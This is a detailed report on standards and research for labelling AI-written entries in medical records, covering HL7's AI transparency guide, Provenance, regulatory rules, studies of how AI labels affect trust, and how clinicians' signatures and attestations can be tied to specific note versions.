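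HL7 lists the compulsory label among its "compatible" changes. That description is fair for systems that read data, since an extra label does no harm. But a system that recorded only Provenance, as the ballot version allowed, would no longer meet the requirements.

The guide no longer has the experimental codes for human review, so Provenance is its only place to record a reviewer. HL7 also added an extension for the certainty of an AI inference. A system could use it to store a model's estimate that a scan has an 80% probability of showing pneumonia, which doctors might find useful if the model's probabilities are accurate. The number could mislead when the AI copies text from other text. In the penicillin example, the agent might correctly record 99% certainty that the note contains "no known allergies", but a doctor could easily read that as 99% certainty that the patient has no known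 allergies.

### The German deployment

The two German practices offer the clearest account so far of the guide in daily use. According to Health Samurai, Malte Sussdorff of cognovis described the process at the August meeting. Software transcribes speech and replaces identifying details before the text reaches the language model. The model extracts information from the text and suggests FHIR resources, such as a diagnosis. The doctor approves the suggestions, and the system saves them with Provenance attached.

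This system saves entries only after the doctor approves them, so she would have seen "no known allergies" as a separate proposed entry. She might still have approved it without thinking, but she would have had one more chance to notice the mistake than she had in the penicillin example.

Sussdorff reported that connecting the guide to the product and its screens took about an hour with an AI coding agent, and implementation then took a day. This suggests the guide takes little work to adopt for a small supplier that controls its own software. A hospital that has to coordinate a record system, an AI scribe and a billing tool from three companies should expect more work.

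Until the August meeting, the German system recorded Provenance but no AIAST label. Moehrke persuaded Sussdorff to add the label, and Sussdorff opened a request for it during the call. The label will control when the on-screen tag appears. The deployment shows that the method works technically, but its effect on safety is unknown because Health Samurai gives no figures on how often doctors open the Provenance details behind the tag or whether they catch errors as a result.

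### Entries that nobody reviewed

HL7 acknowledges that the AIAST label does not show whether anyone reviewed an entry. In Provenance, naming the reviewer is optional even when a system records everything else.

As a result, a missing reviewer could mean that nobody reviewed the entry or that the software never records reviewers. A clinic could remove this doubt with a local rule requiring every AI-written allergy or medicine entry to have Provenance that either names a reviewer or states that there was none. The guide allows such additions, but it has no standard way to record that nobody reviewed an entry, so other hospitals' software might not be able to interpret the clinic's version.

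Even a reviewer's name in the record shows only that the system assigned that person the role. The meaning of their approval depends on how the system links it to the record and what they were asked to check.

### Several AI systems in a row

At least three AI systems contributed to the false allergy entry: the AI scribe's speech recognition, its language model and the agent. The guide doesn't explain how to record chains of AI systems. HL7 mentions a few possibilities, including using several Provenance resources or listing the AI system in the description of each input, but leaves the choice to future work.

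The problem came up at the August meeting because Health Samurai was building a voice agent that fills in a questionnaire during a phone call. Gino Canessa of Microsoft thought the agent would need three Provenance resources, one each for transcribing the call, extracting the answers and filling in the form. The German system already works similarly. It saves the transcript as its own resource, with a dictation label and its own Provenance, then passes the text to the next step.

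Separate records are the best of these options. They would let an investigator trace the penicillin error from the allergy entry to the note, then to the transcript and the recording. If the transcript correctly mentions penicillin, the language model caused the error; otherwise, speech recognition did. A single Provenance resource listing three AI systems could not show which one was at fault.

The method has three practical difficulties. A clinic that buys an AI scribe may receive only the finished note, not the steps that produced it. A system may also discard intermediate results, as in HL7's own example of an AI-assisted appointment, where it keeps the final report but not the AI's preliminary analysis. And if two suppliers record the chain of steps differently, software written for one may not be able to read the other's records.

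It can also be unclear whose authority an AI agent acts on. FHIR has an optional field for the person or organisation that a participant represents. If the clinic switched on the agent that updated the allergy list, entering the doctor in this field would wrongly imply that she had asked for the update. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government appendix, describes standards for identifying agents and delegating authority to them as still evolving.

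### Which version wrote it

If a model turns out to have a fault, a hospital will want to know which version wrote each entry. HL7 only requires the Device resource for an AI system to identify it as artificial intelligence. Systems must be able to handle the manufacturer, model number and version when these exist, but can leave them blank.

A clinic may often be unable to record exactly which version of an AI scribe it used. AI scribes usually run on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can change the model without the clinic installing anything. The product may show no version number, or only the number of the app on the doctor's phone. Even from a version number as detailed as "10.23-23423", which HL7's *FHIR IG analytics* gives for a sample device, a clinic may not be able to tell whether the supplier changed the speech recognition, the language model or the prompt.

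HL7 suggests creating a new Device resource for each new model, prompt or software version. If a clinic instead edits the existing resource, every old entry that points to it will seem to come from the new version. In the penicillin example, overwriting "2.4.1" with "2.5.0" would remove the faulty version number from the record.

When a product doesn't show its version, the clinic can still record the supplier, the product and the exact time, and later ask the supplier which model was running then. The supplier can answer only if it keeps a history of changes, so clinics should ask for one in the contract.

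### Copying and exporting

The AIAST label applies to a resource, not to the words inside it, so when a doctor copies a paragraph from an AI-drafted note into a new one, the label is lost. Under the guide, the new note should also have a label because AI produced part of it, but the software would have to identify where the paragraph came from. Record systems that track the source of pasted text, as Epic does, could carry the label over, but systems that record only that text was typed or pasted could not.

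Exporting a record causes similar losses. The guide covers only FHIR data. HL7 acknowledges that hospitals also use CDA and HL7 v2, an older message format, and leaves both to possible future work. A program that converts a FHIR allergy to one of these formats has no official rule for where to put the label. It could name the AI system as a device author in a CDA document, but the receiving hospital might not expect to find it there. A printed or faxed allergy list has no `meta` section, so the label appears only if the software prints it.

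Provenance is even easier to lose, because it is a separate resource. A program that requests a patient's allergies gets the allergy entries and their labels, but not the Provenance unless it asks for that as well. FHIR allows a program to request both at once:

```
GET /AllergyIntolerance?patient=p1&_revinclude=Provenance:target
```

A hospital that leaves out the part recording the source would receive "no known allergies" with an AI label but couldn't see that it came from the visit note. Before relying on the label, a clinic should send a test record through each export route it usually uses and check what arrives.

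### What certification rules require

Neither the US certification rule HTI-1 nor the European Health Data Space requires record systems to mark individual entries as AI-written.

HTI-1 is a 2024 rule from the US federal office that certifies health record software. It covers predictive decision support, meaning tools that use patterns learned from data to help with clinical decisions. If a certified system supplies such a tool, users must be able to see 31 kinds of information about it, including who developed it, what it is for and how the developer tested it. This information, which resembles a model card, may help a hospital choose or judge a tool, but it is not attached to the entries the tool produces. An AI scribe that only writes up conversations may fall outside the definition of predictive decision support.

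Certified US systems must also be able to share basic provenance for an entry, including the author's organisation and the time. In the penicillin example, the false allergy entry would meet that requirement with the clinic's name and "19:42", and the receiving hospital would not learn whether AI was involved.

The HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 would remove the model-card requirements as part of a plan to drop more than half of the certification criteria. Hospitals and medical practices would then have to get the same information from suppliers through contracts, which is easier for a large health system than for a two-doctor practice.

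The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation on sharing health data, in force since March 2025. Its main requirements for record systems apply to patient summaries (which include allergies) and prescriptions from March 2029, and to laboratory results, scans and discharge reports from 2031. Record systems will need one component for exchanging data in a common European format and another for logging who accessed it. Records must also show which health professional and healthcare provider made or updated an entry, and when.

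That last duty is written for entries made by a professional. The agent in the penicillin example is not a health professional, and no professional requested or approved the update. A supplier might try to comply by naming the doctor who signed the note, which would hide the AI's role. Adding an AIAST label and a Provenance resource would avoid this, but the regulation does not require either.

Some developers are trying to connect the two systems. HL7 Austria's *EUAITransparencyIG* (2026), an early draft from June, adds European legal details to AI Provenance. Each record would have to state whether the data serves the patient's care or a secondary purpose such as research, and the legal basis for processing it under EU privacy law. The draft is stricter than HL7's guide in requiring the start and end time of the AI's work and at least one source. It is also narrower, covering only AI-generated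 observations, such as test results, so an allergy entry would not fit. Its list of participants accepts only AI systems, so the doctor who checked the result cannot be recorded there.

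## How an AI label changes readers' trust

A record system can store an AI label without displaying it, so a clinic has to decide which readers will see one and what it will say. In experiments, patients rate medical messages slightly lower when they think AI wrote them, and adding that a doctor reviewed the text has not raised ratings in the most relevant tests. Clinicians think less of colleagues who rely on AI for decisions. Researchers know much less about readers like the second doctor in the penicillin example, who has to decide whether to believe a colleague's note. No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI label on a clinical note affects what the next clinician does with it.

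### Patients reading messages

The most useful study for clinics that send AI-drafted replies is *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed the patient advisory committee of Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023, and 1,455 of the 2,511 members responded. Each survey showed an invented patient's question and a reply. Respondents rated their satisfaction, the reply's usefulness and how cared for they felt.

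The study used a factorial design that independently varied the topic (a repeat prescription, a drug side effect or a possible cancer on a scan), the real author (AI or doctors) and the label (AI, human or none). Each respondent received up to three of the 18 combinations. Some doctors' replies were labelled as AI and some AI replies as human, so the researchers could separate reactions to the text from reactions to the label.

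| Replies | Respondents satisfied |
|---|---|
| Written by AI | 85.0% |
| Written by doctors | 75.6% |
| With an AI label | 78.0% |
| With a human label | 82.0% |
| With no label | 81.0% |

On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI's text 0.30 points higher for satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37) and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But they rated messages with an AI label 0.13 points lower than those with a human label (0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than those with no label.

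Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had really written the text. The seriousness of the topic made no clear difference to the label's effect either. If the effects of author and label add up, a correctly labelled AI reply would still score 0.17 points above a correctly labelled doctor's reply. However, the sample may have been too small to detect an interaction between author and label.

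The AI replies came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They tended to be longer and more detailed than the doctors' replies, which may explain much of their advantage. The 0.30-point preference is therefore weak evidence about current models. The label's effect depends less on the model because it also applied to the doctors' text, though attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023. The study's doctors also checked the AI replies for accuracy, so the study cannot show whether a label helps patients notice a mistake.

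The respondents were older and better educated than the committee members who did not reply, and they were judging someone else's messages. A much smaller British study also found that readers preferred AI text when they did not know its source. Bass, Bodimeade and Choudhury (2025), in *A quality improvement project of patient perception of AI-generated discharge summaries*, asked 47 parents of children having tonsillectomies to compare four discharge letters. The parents found the two AI letters easier to read and rated their medical information more highly.

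Without a label, many readers cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one of them, by Nov and colleagues, 392 US adults identified the author correctly only about 65% of the time.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, isolated the label's effect by giving everyone the same text. Participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told them that the replies came from a doctor, an AI chatbot or a combination of the two. In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, those told that a doctor had replied rated the advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathetic than those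 told that an AI had. Differences of about 0.2 standard deviations are conventionally considered small. The label did not affect how easy people found the text to understand.

The second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. This matters more than lower satisfaction because patients who ignore sound advice may come to harm.

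What people say about AI text may not predict what they do, though. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the fictitious service that had supposedly produced the advice. In the AI group, 18.5% did so, compared with 19.3% in the doctor group, although saving a link may show only curiosity. Research outside medicine has found a similar gap. The 2025 paper *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* found that labels had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,601 Americans and found that labelled messages were just as persuasive.

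*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment published in June 2026, found that people still gave more credit to advice that supposedly came from a nurse than to the same kind of advice from AI. However, the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. A label may therefore offer little protection against a plausible error. The patient in the penicillin example would notice "no known allergies" because she knows it is false, but she might not question a wrong dose that looked ordinary.

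### Adding that a doctor reviewed the text

The third group in Reis and colleagues' experiments provides the closest test of a label such as "AI-drafted, reviewed by a clinician". These participants believed that the advice came from a chatbot and that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented it. They rated it no more reliable or empathetic than did participants who thought it came from AI alone. With 350 people per group, the first experiment could have missed a very small benefit.

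This combined label was the accurate one for every reply in the study, because the researchers had generated the text with ChatGPT and a doctor had then edited it and checked its medical accuracy. Participants gave the highest ratings when the label didn't mention AI.

When asked directly, people say that human involvement matters to them. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about clinical trial documents, patients trusted humans working alone the most and AI working alone the least, and they wanted both human review and disclosure. These answers are compatible with the experiments, since patients may want a doctor to review AI text and still prefer that the doctor write it.

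Readers' trust may also depend on who wrote the first draft. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 US adults which way of diagnosing a complex case they would trust most. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor working alone, 26.7% chose a doctor working first and then consulting AI, and 7.8% chose AI making the diagnosis with a doctor checking it. Drafting a message is less consequential than making a diagnosis, but an AI-drafted reply also puts AI first, the order respondents trusted less. A clinic might win more trust by describing the doctor as the writer and AI as her assistant, but that would be misleading if the AI composed the text.

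### Patients' opinions of doctors who use AI

A label can also affect what patients think of the doctor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) showed 1,276 US adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. One version did not mention AI, while the others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors on a scale from 1 to 5.

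| AI use in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating. Even administrative use, which is how most clinics would describe an AI scribe, lowered the trustworthiness rating by 0.22 points, or about 6%. The differences between the three kinds of AI use were not statistically significant, so people may have reacted to the mention of AI more than to what the doctor did with it.

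Patients seem less concerned when they talk about their own doctors. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants said that AI use would not change their opinion of their doctor, and some saw it as a sign of keeping up to date. Participants may have wanted to seem open-minded, but a long relationship with a doctor could also outweigh the effect of an AI label. An experiment that uses advertisements for unfamiliar doctors cannot test this. A clinic should probably expect a larger loss of trust among new patients than among existing ones.

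In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read human-written news, travel advice, health information and jokes. When they thought AI had helped, they were less satisfied and thought less of the creator, but they did not judge the content differently. Reis and colleagues, however, found that readers rated medical advice as less reliable when they believed AI was involved, perhaps because people without medical training rely more on the source when they cannot check the facts.

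Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found the same loss of trust in many other kinds of work. Their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including professors, analysts and investment funds. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the university's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

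Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. The loss of trust was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, and largest when someone else revealed the AI use. A clinic that keeps an AI label in its data but leaves it out of the patient's message risks this larger loss, because the patient may later find the label in a downloaded record.

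In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tested an explanation for why disclosing AI use reduces trust, and replicated their result. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less normal, and made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic. Together, these impressions accounted for the loss of trust. Doubts about commitment might explain why "reviewed by a human" helps so little, since observers look for signs of real effort and adding a standard phrase to the bottom of a message requires no effort.

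### Clinicians judging colleagues

Clinicians can judge a doctor's use of AI much more harshly than patients do. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine to rate a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that the doctor had used no AI, had used it to verify a decision, or had relied on it as the main decision-making tool.

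| The doctor's use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's care experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

For clinical skill, the gap between the top and bottom rows is about 1.5 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of the AI label on reliability in Reis and colleagues' first experiment. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues described a doctor handing over a treatment decision, which is a stronger reason for distrust than a label on a message. Their participants were also volunteers from one health system. Even so, the doctor's rating was almost a full point lower when the doctor used AI only as a second check, although participants generally thought such tools were useful for accuracy.

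Neither use of AI in the study matches an AI scribe, which writes up decisions the doctor has already made. Colleagues may be more forgiving of scribe use. But clinicians who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI have a reason to conceal it whenever disclosure is voluntary. It is therefore better for software to apply the label automatically than for each doctor to decide. Where most doctors use an AI scribe, an automatic label also does not single anyone out.

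### Whether a label makes the next clinician check

An AI label on a note could make a later clinician check the note more carefully, lead her to dismiss sound information, or have no effect. The most closely related experiment suggests that the label may change her opinion of the text without changing what she does.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor examined eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some doctors read that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

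Gaube and colleagues found no evidence that the AI label made doctors check advice more carefully or dismiss sound advice. It had no significant effect on how often they caught wrong suggestions, or on how many mistakes they made in the six cases where the advice was sound. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as AI, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much. Wrong advice was persuasive whatever its apparent source, and it misled 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors on both of the cases where they received it.

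These doctors had the X-ray in front of them and only needed to look harder at it. The second doctor in the penicillin example would have to question the patient or find the recording. That takes more effort, so a label might prompt even less checking. But she cannot judge the allergy line by reading it, so its source might matter more to her, and the X-ray experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

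Doctors' opinions of AI advice also vary between studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, they rated advice labeled as AI more highly than advice labeled as human. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so the experiment could not test whether a label helps doctors catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found that clinicians accepted wrong AI recommendations in some studies and distrusted or ignored AI output in others.

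Most research on AI-written clinical text hides the author from readers, which is a good way to compare quality but cannot show how a label affects trust. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, for example, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records without knowing who wrote each one. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians could not reliably tell AI advice from an expert's, and gave higher ratings to text they believed an expert had written. Their beliefs may have influenced their ratings, but they may also have assumed that the better answers came from experts.

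The closest evidence on real notes comes from interviews with 25 doctors at the University of California, Davis, reported in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. One doctor who had a bad experience with the AI scribe had become wary of referrals from colleagues who used it. Another questioned some AI-scribed notes because "I don't know well everyone proofreads it", but added that they sometimes contained more information than a colleague's usual short notes. These doubts may or may not lead the doctors to check the notes. The first doctor's bad experience could also lead them to dismiss colleagues' accurate notes.

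Researchers could test this directly by giving clinicians the same set of notes, some with a planted error, and showing an AI label to a random half of them. They would then count how many errors each group caught and how much correct information each group ignored or rechecked. Until someone runs such a test, a hospital should not count an AI label as a safeguard against errors that the signer missed.

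A link to the source may be more useful than a warning. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes a tool that lets clinicians click on a sentence in an AI summary to see its source material. Users gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and said that checking took less effort. These responses do not show that users caught more errors.

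### Text without a label

Labels may also change how people read the text around them. Psychologists call one version of this the implied truth effect. When fact-checkers mark some false stories, readers may assume that someone has checked the unmarked ones. AI labels could similarly make unlabelled text seem human-written.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants saw 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. For two of the three groups, the researchers labelled three of the six AI images. The labels reduced belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in any one unlabelled image by a tiny amount, roughly 0.05 standard deviations.

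*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same spillover in two much larger experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants in total. The labels also made people less likely to believe posts whose claims were true. If readers of clinical records reacted the same way, they would doubt accurate AI-drafted notes and trust unlabelled entries too much. Neither study tested medical text, and doctors reading a chart may behave differently from social media users.

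In medicine, respondents in the Duke study rated unlabelled messages about as highly as those with a human label, which suggests they assumed a person had written them. This assumption came from ordinary habit, as the study did not test whether seeing labels on some messages made unlabelled ones more credible.

A wrong label may be worse than a missing one. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants saw real and AI-generated faces, some with the wrong label, and their reactions followed the label more closely than the true source. Naming a doctor as the author of an AI agent's entry in a record could mislead readers in the same way.

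The practical danger is greatest when a clinic labels only part of what AI writes. Suppose the clinic in the penicillin example visibly labels the AI scribe's notes but not the agent's updates to the allergy list. The second doctor might treat the note with caution and use the unlabelled allergy list to confirm it. A clinic that cannot label everything should start with entries that no person approved. Marking data from hospitals that do not use AI labels as "origin unknown" would be more honest than leaving the label blank.

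### The case for telling patients

Some laws require clinics to disclose AI use to patients, but many messages fall outside them. The argument for hiding AI use in those cases is that disclosure makes patients slightly less satisfied and may make them less willing to follow good advice. Cavalier and colleagues also report bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's view that a bare disclosure means little to patients and a full technical explanation may overwhelm them.

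Cavalier and colleagues nevertheless conclude that health systems should disclose AI use in simple terms. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power. The measured effect on satisfaction is also small, since 78% of respondents were satisfied with messages that had an AI label.

Another problem with leaving out the label to avoid that effect is that, if patients assume a person wrote the message, part of their satisfaction rests on a false belief. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had exchanged friendly messages about medication and appointments with a clinic representative called Jennifer. When she arrived at the clinic and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. She would probably have rated Jennifer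 highly in a satisfaction survey the day before.

Campos and colleagues argue that patients judge whether a health system respects them by its disclosure of AI use. Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, wanted AI-generated messages clearly distinguished from notes written by clinicians. One wanted to know "upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results", which the label "AI-generated" does not indicate.

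Reduced willingness to follow advice is a stronger objection to AI labels than reduced satisfaction. A label respects a patient's right to know, but it does her serious harm if it makes her stop taking a medicine she needs. Reis and colleagues measured only what people said they would do in a hypothetical case, so the real effect could be smaller. The better response is to give patients a quick way to ask a clinician about the message, so that those who doubt it call instead of ignoring it.

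Patients also need a way to correct what they read. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' discussions about notes that patients can read, argues that disclosure rarely changes care unless people can act on it. The patient in the penicillin example gains little from learning that AI wrote "no known allergies" if the clinic takes three months to correct the error.

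Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI use, but they think this would be hard to manage. The clinic would have to record each choice and apply it to every message, and patients who decline may not realise what they are missing. A short notice with a link to further details gives patients much the same choice with less administration.

### Choosing the words

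In a follow-up survey by the Duke team, 893 people ranked five disclosure statements. The favourite, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues note that it was the shortest and say that Duke is adopting it. It also names the doctor as the writer and does not mention AI, and either feature could explain its popularity. The survey did not test how each statement affected satisfaction with a message.

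That wording is inaccurate for a message that AI drafted and a doctor approved, because the AI was the author and the doctor was the signer. It suits a reply that a doctor wrote herself and tidied with software. "AI-generated" understates the clinician's role when she has substantially rewritten the text. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on news labels, cites evidence that such labels reduce belief in headlines because readers assume that no human was involved.

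| Wording | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Lowers belief in news headlines | Hides any human contribution |
| "Written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" | First choice of 33% in the Duke survey | Misnames the author of an AI draft |
| AI chatbot, with a doctor revising the text | Rated no better than AI alone by Reis and colleagues' participants | Does not say what the doctor checked |

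A more accurate notice might read: "AI drafted this message. Dr T. checked the medicines and doses against your record. Call us if anything looks wrong." Nobody appears to have tested this kind of wording on patients, and it might not restore the trust lost by mentioning AI. Patients would still learn what the doctor checked and how to report an error. A clinic could use this notice only when the doctor had made those checks.

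Clinicians need different information. The second doctor in the penicillin example needs to know whether anyone asked the patient, not reassurance that her colleague was involved. Beside the allergy entry, the software could display "Copied by AI from the visit note of 3 November; not confirmed with the patient." It could take the first half of that label from the Provenance resource, but the second half depends on the clinic recording what people verified.

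## Linking a record to the person who approved it

A clinic that wants to display "not confirmed with the patient" beside an allergy needs a signature that shows who signed, exactly which version of the text they signed, when they signed it, and what they claim to have done. US rules on medical records are strict about the name and the date but much looser about the version and the claim.

### What US rules require

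A federal rule, 42 CFR 482.24, requires every medical record entry in hospitals that treat Medicare patients to be legible, complete, dated and timed (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The "person responsible for providing or evaluating the service" must also authenticate each entry by signing it in a way that identifies them. An order, such as a prescription, must be signed by the practitioner who gave it or, if state law and hospital policy allow, by another practitioner responsible for the patient.

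Under guidance from CMS (2013), inspectors ask the hospital to demonstrate how its system protects entries and verifies electronic signatures, and they check whether people authenticate documents after creating them. A doctor who set her account to sign every AI draft automatically would fail that check, because she would be approving drafts before they were written.

The hospital rule assumes that a person is responsible for each entry. The clinic in the penicillin example is not a hospital, so the rule does not apply there. In a hospital, someone would have to authenticate the agent's allergy entry, because the rule covers all entries, including those written by AI.

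Medicare's payment rules apply to clinics too, but they require little detail about what the signer did. According to RACmonitor (2018), a news service about Medicare audits, a doctor's signature on a scribe's note indicates that the note "adequately documents the care provided". The scribe doesn't have to sign, so the finished note may not show that anyone but the doctor worked on it.

A claims reviewer can learn even less from the wording of an electronic signature. AAPC, a membership body for medical coders, lists phrases such as "Verified by", "Authenticated by", "Electronically approved by" and "Closed by", each followed by the provider's name. These phrases describe different acts in ordinary English, and a person can close a file without reading it, but they all appear to count equally for payment. The rule for rubber stamps is more exact. Medicare allows stamps only for signers with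 a physical disability, and Noridian states that a provider who uses one certifies that they have reviewed the document.

The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has a better rule in 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records that companies keep under FDA requirements, such as manufacturing and clinical trial records, but not ordinary visit notes. Its section on signatures, eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must appear wherever people read the record, including on screen.

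A clinic could adopt this rule voluntarily. The doctor in the penicillin example could then have signed for "responsibility" without claiming "review" or "authorship". The rule would have required her to choose a word, though she could still have chosen the wrong one.

### Tying the signature to one version

Suppose Dr A signs a note at 10:15 and a colleague changes a medicine's dose at 11:00. If the database stores only "signed by Dr A" beside the note's number, her signature will seem to cover a dose she never saw. The "Signature/record linking" section of Part 11 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 2024) addresses this problem by requiring a link strong enough that nobody can detach a signature by ordinary means and use it to falsify a record.

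Software can make such a link with a cryptographic hash, a short value that it calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a value that begins `d7a8fbb3`. Adding a full stop at the end changes the beginning to `ef537f25`. A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long, so the chance that a given altered note has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷.

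For the visit note, the process would run as follows.

1. When the doctor clicks "sign", the software freezes the text, including any laboratory results it has pulled in.
2. It calculates the hash, *h* = H(note).
3. It combines *h* with the doctor's name, the time and the meaning of her signature.
4. It signs this combined statement with the doctor's private key, a secret number that only she can use.
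5. Later, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key signed the statement. They then recalculate the hash of the stored note and compare it with *h*.

If the colleague has changed the dose, the hashes will differ. The doctor's signature remains valid for the 10:15 version, but the 11:00 version needs its own signature.

The private key is necessary because a hash alone is easy to replace. An administrator who can edit the note in the database can probably also recalculate the hash and store the new one. But without the doctor's private key, the administrator can't sign the new hash as the doctor. This protection disappears if the system stores everyone's keys where the administrator can use them.

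Two systems may store the same FHIR allergy entry with its fields in a different order, which changes the hash even though the medical content is identical. They have to agree on a standard arrangement before calculating the hash. A simpler method is to refer to a numbered version of the resource, such as `DocumentReference/visit-note/_history/3`. This is enough when readers trust the server to keep its version history intact, and it would improve on a Provenance resource that points to "the visit note" without specifying a version.

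Neither method shows what the doctor looked at. The hash would match even if the allergy line was off the bottom of her screen.

### Three ways to attest to the same note

The wording of the attestation determines what a later reader can learn about the allergy line. Any of the statements below could accompany the same signature on the same version.

| Attestation | Example | What the second doctor learns |
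|---|---|---|
| Bare signature | "Electronically signed by Dr A, 3 November, 10:15" | Dr A accepted the note |
| General statement | "I have reviewed and edited this AI-drafted note" | AI drafted the note, and Dr A says she read and changed it |
| Structured statement | "Allergies: not checked. Medicines: compared with the pharmacy record. Examination: performed by me" | Nobody checked the allergy line |

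If a note carries only a general statement that a doctor "reviewed and edited" it, a second doctor can't tell what the first one checked. The claim of editing can at least be tested, because the software records whether the signer changed anything. If a template adds the statement to every note, it will be false whenever a doctor signs a draft unchanged.

Medicare's sample attestation is equally vague about checking. In the full wording, which AAPC reproduces, the doctor does acknowledge that falsifying, omitting or concealing a material fact may bring administrative, civil or criminal liability. The threat of liability would do more to encourage checking if the doctor had to name the facts she had checked.

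A structured statement records each important item, what the signer did about it and what she compared it with. Both people and software can use it. The clinic could have told its agent to copy an allergy only if the statement showed that someone had confirmed it with the patient. The agent would then have left the allergy list unchanged or marked the entry as unconfirmed.

Busy doctors might tick every box without checking. That could make the record worse than a bare signature, since another doctor would see a specific claim that someone had confirmed a patient's allergy. To reduce this risk, a clinic should limit the approval statement to a few items where an error could cause serious harm, leave the boxes empty by default and always offer "not checked". A false tick is also easier to expose than a vague claim. If a doctor ticked "compared with the recording" but the audit log shows that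 she never opened the recording, the clinic can ask her why.

### How senior doctors sign for trainees

Hospitals already have a model for signing someone else's draft. The University of Toledo requires the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, to countersign every resident's note using an approved attestation. Its policy also requires every entry to identify its author, so the resident's name stays on the note alongside the attending physician's signature.

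The better attestations of this kind describe the senior doctor's own actions. In its guidance for teaching physicians, Medicare long accepted a statement that the senior doctor had seen the patient and agreed with the resident's findings. It rejected "agree with above" followed by a signature, because those words did not show that the senior doctor had seen the patient.

An attestation for an AI scribe could follow the same pattern. It would keep the AI's name as author, state what the doctor saw or did herself, and list anything she corrected. For the penicillin note, an honest attestation might read: "AI drafted this note from a recording. I took the history and examined the patient. I have not compared the draft with the recording."

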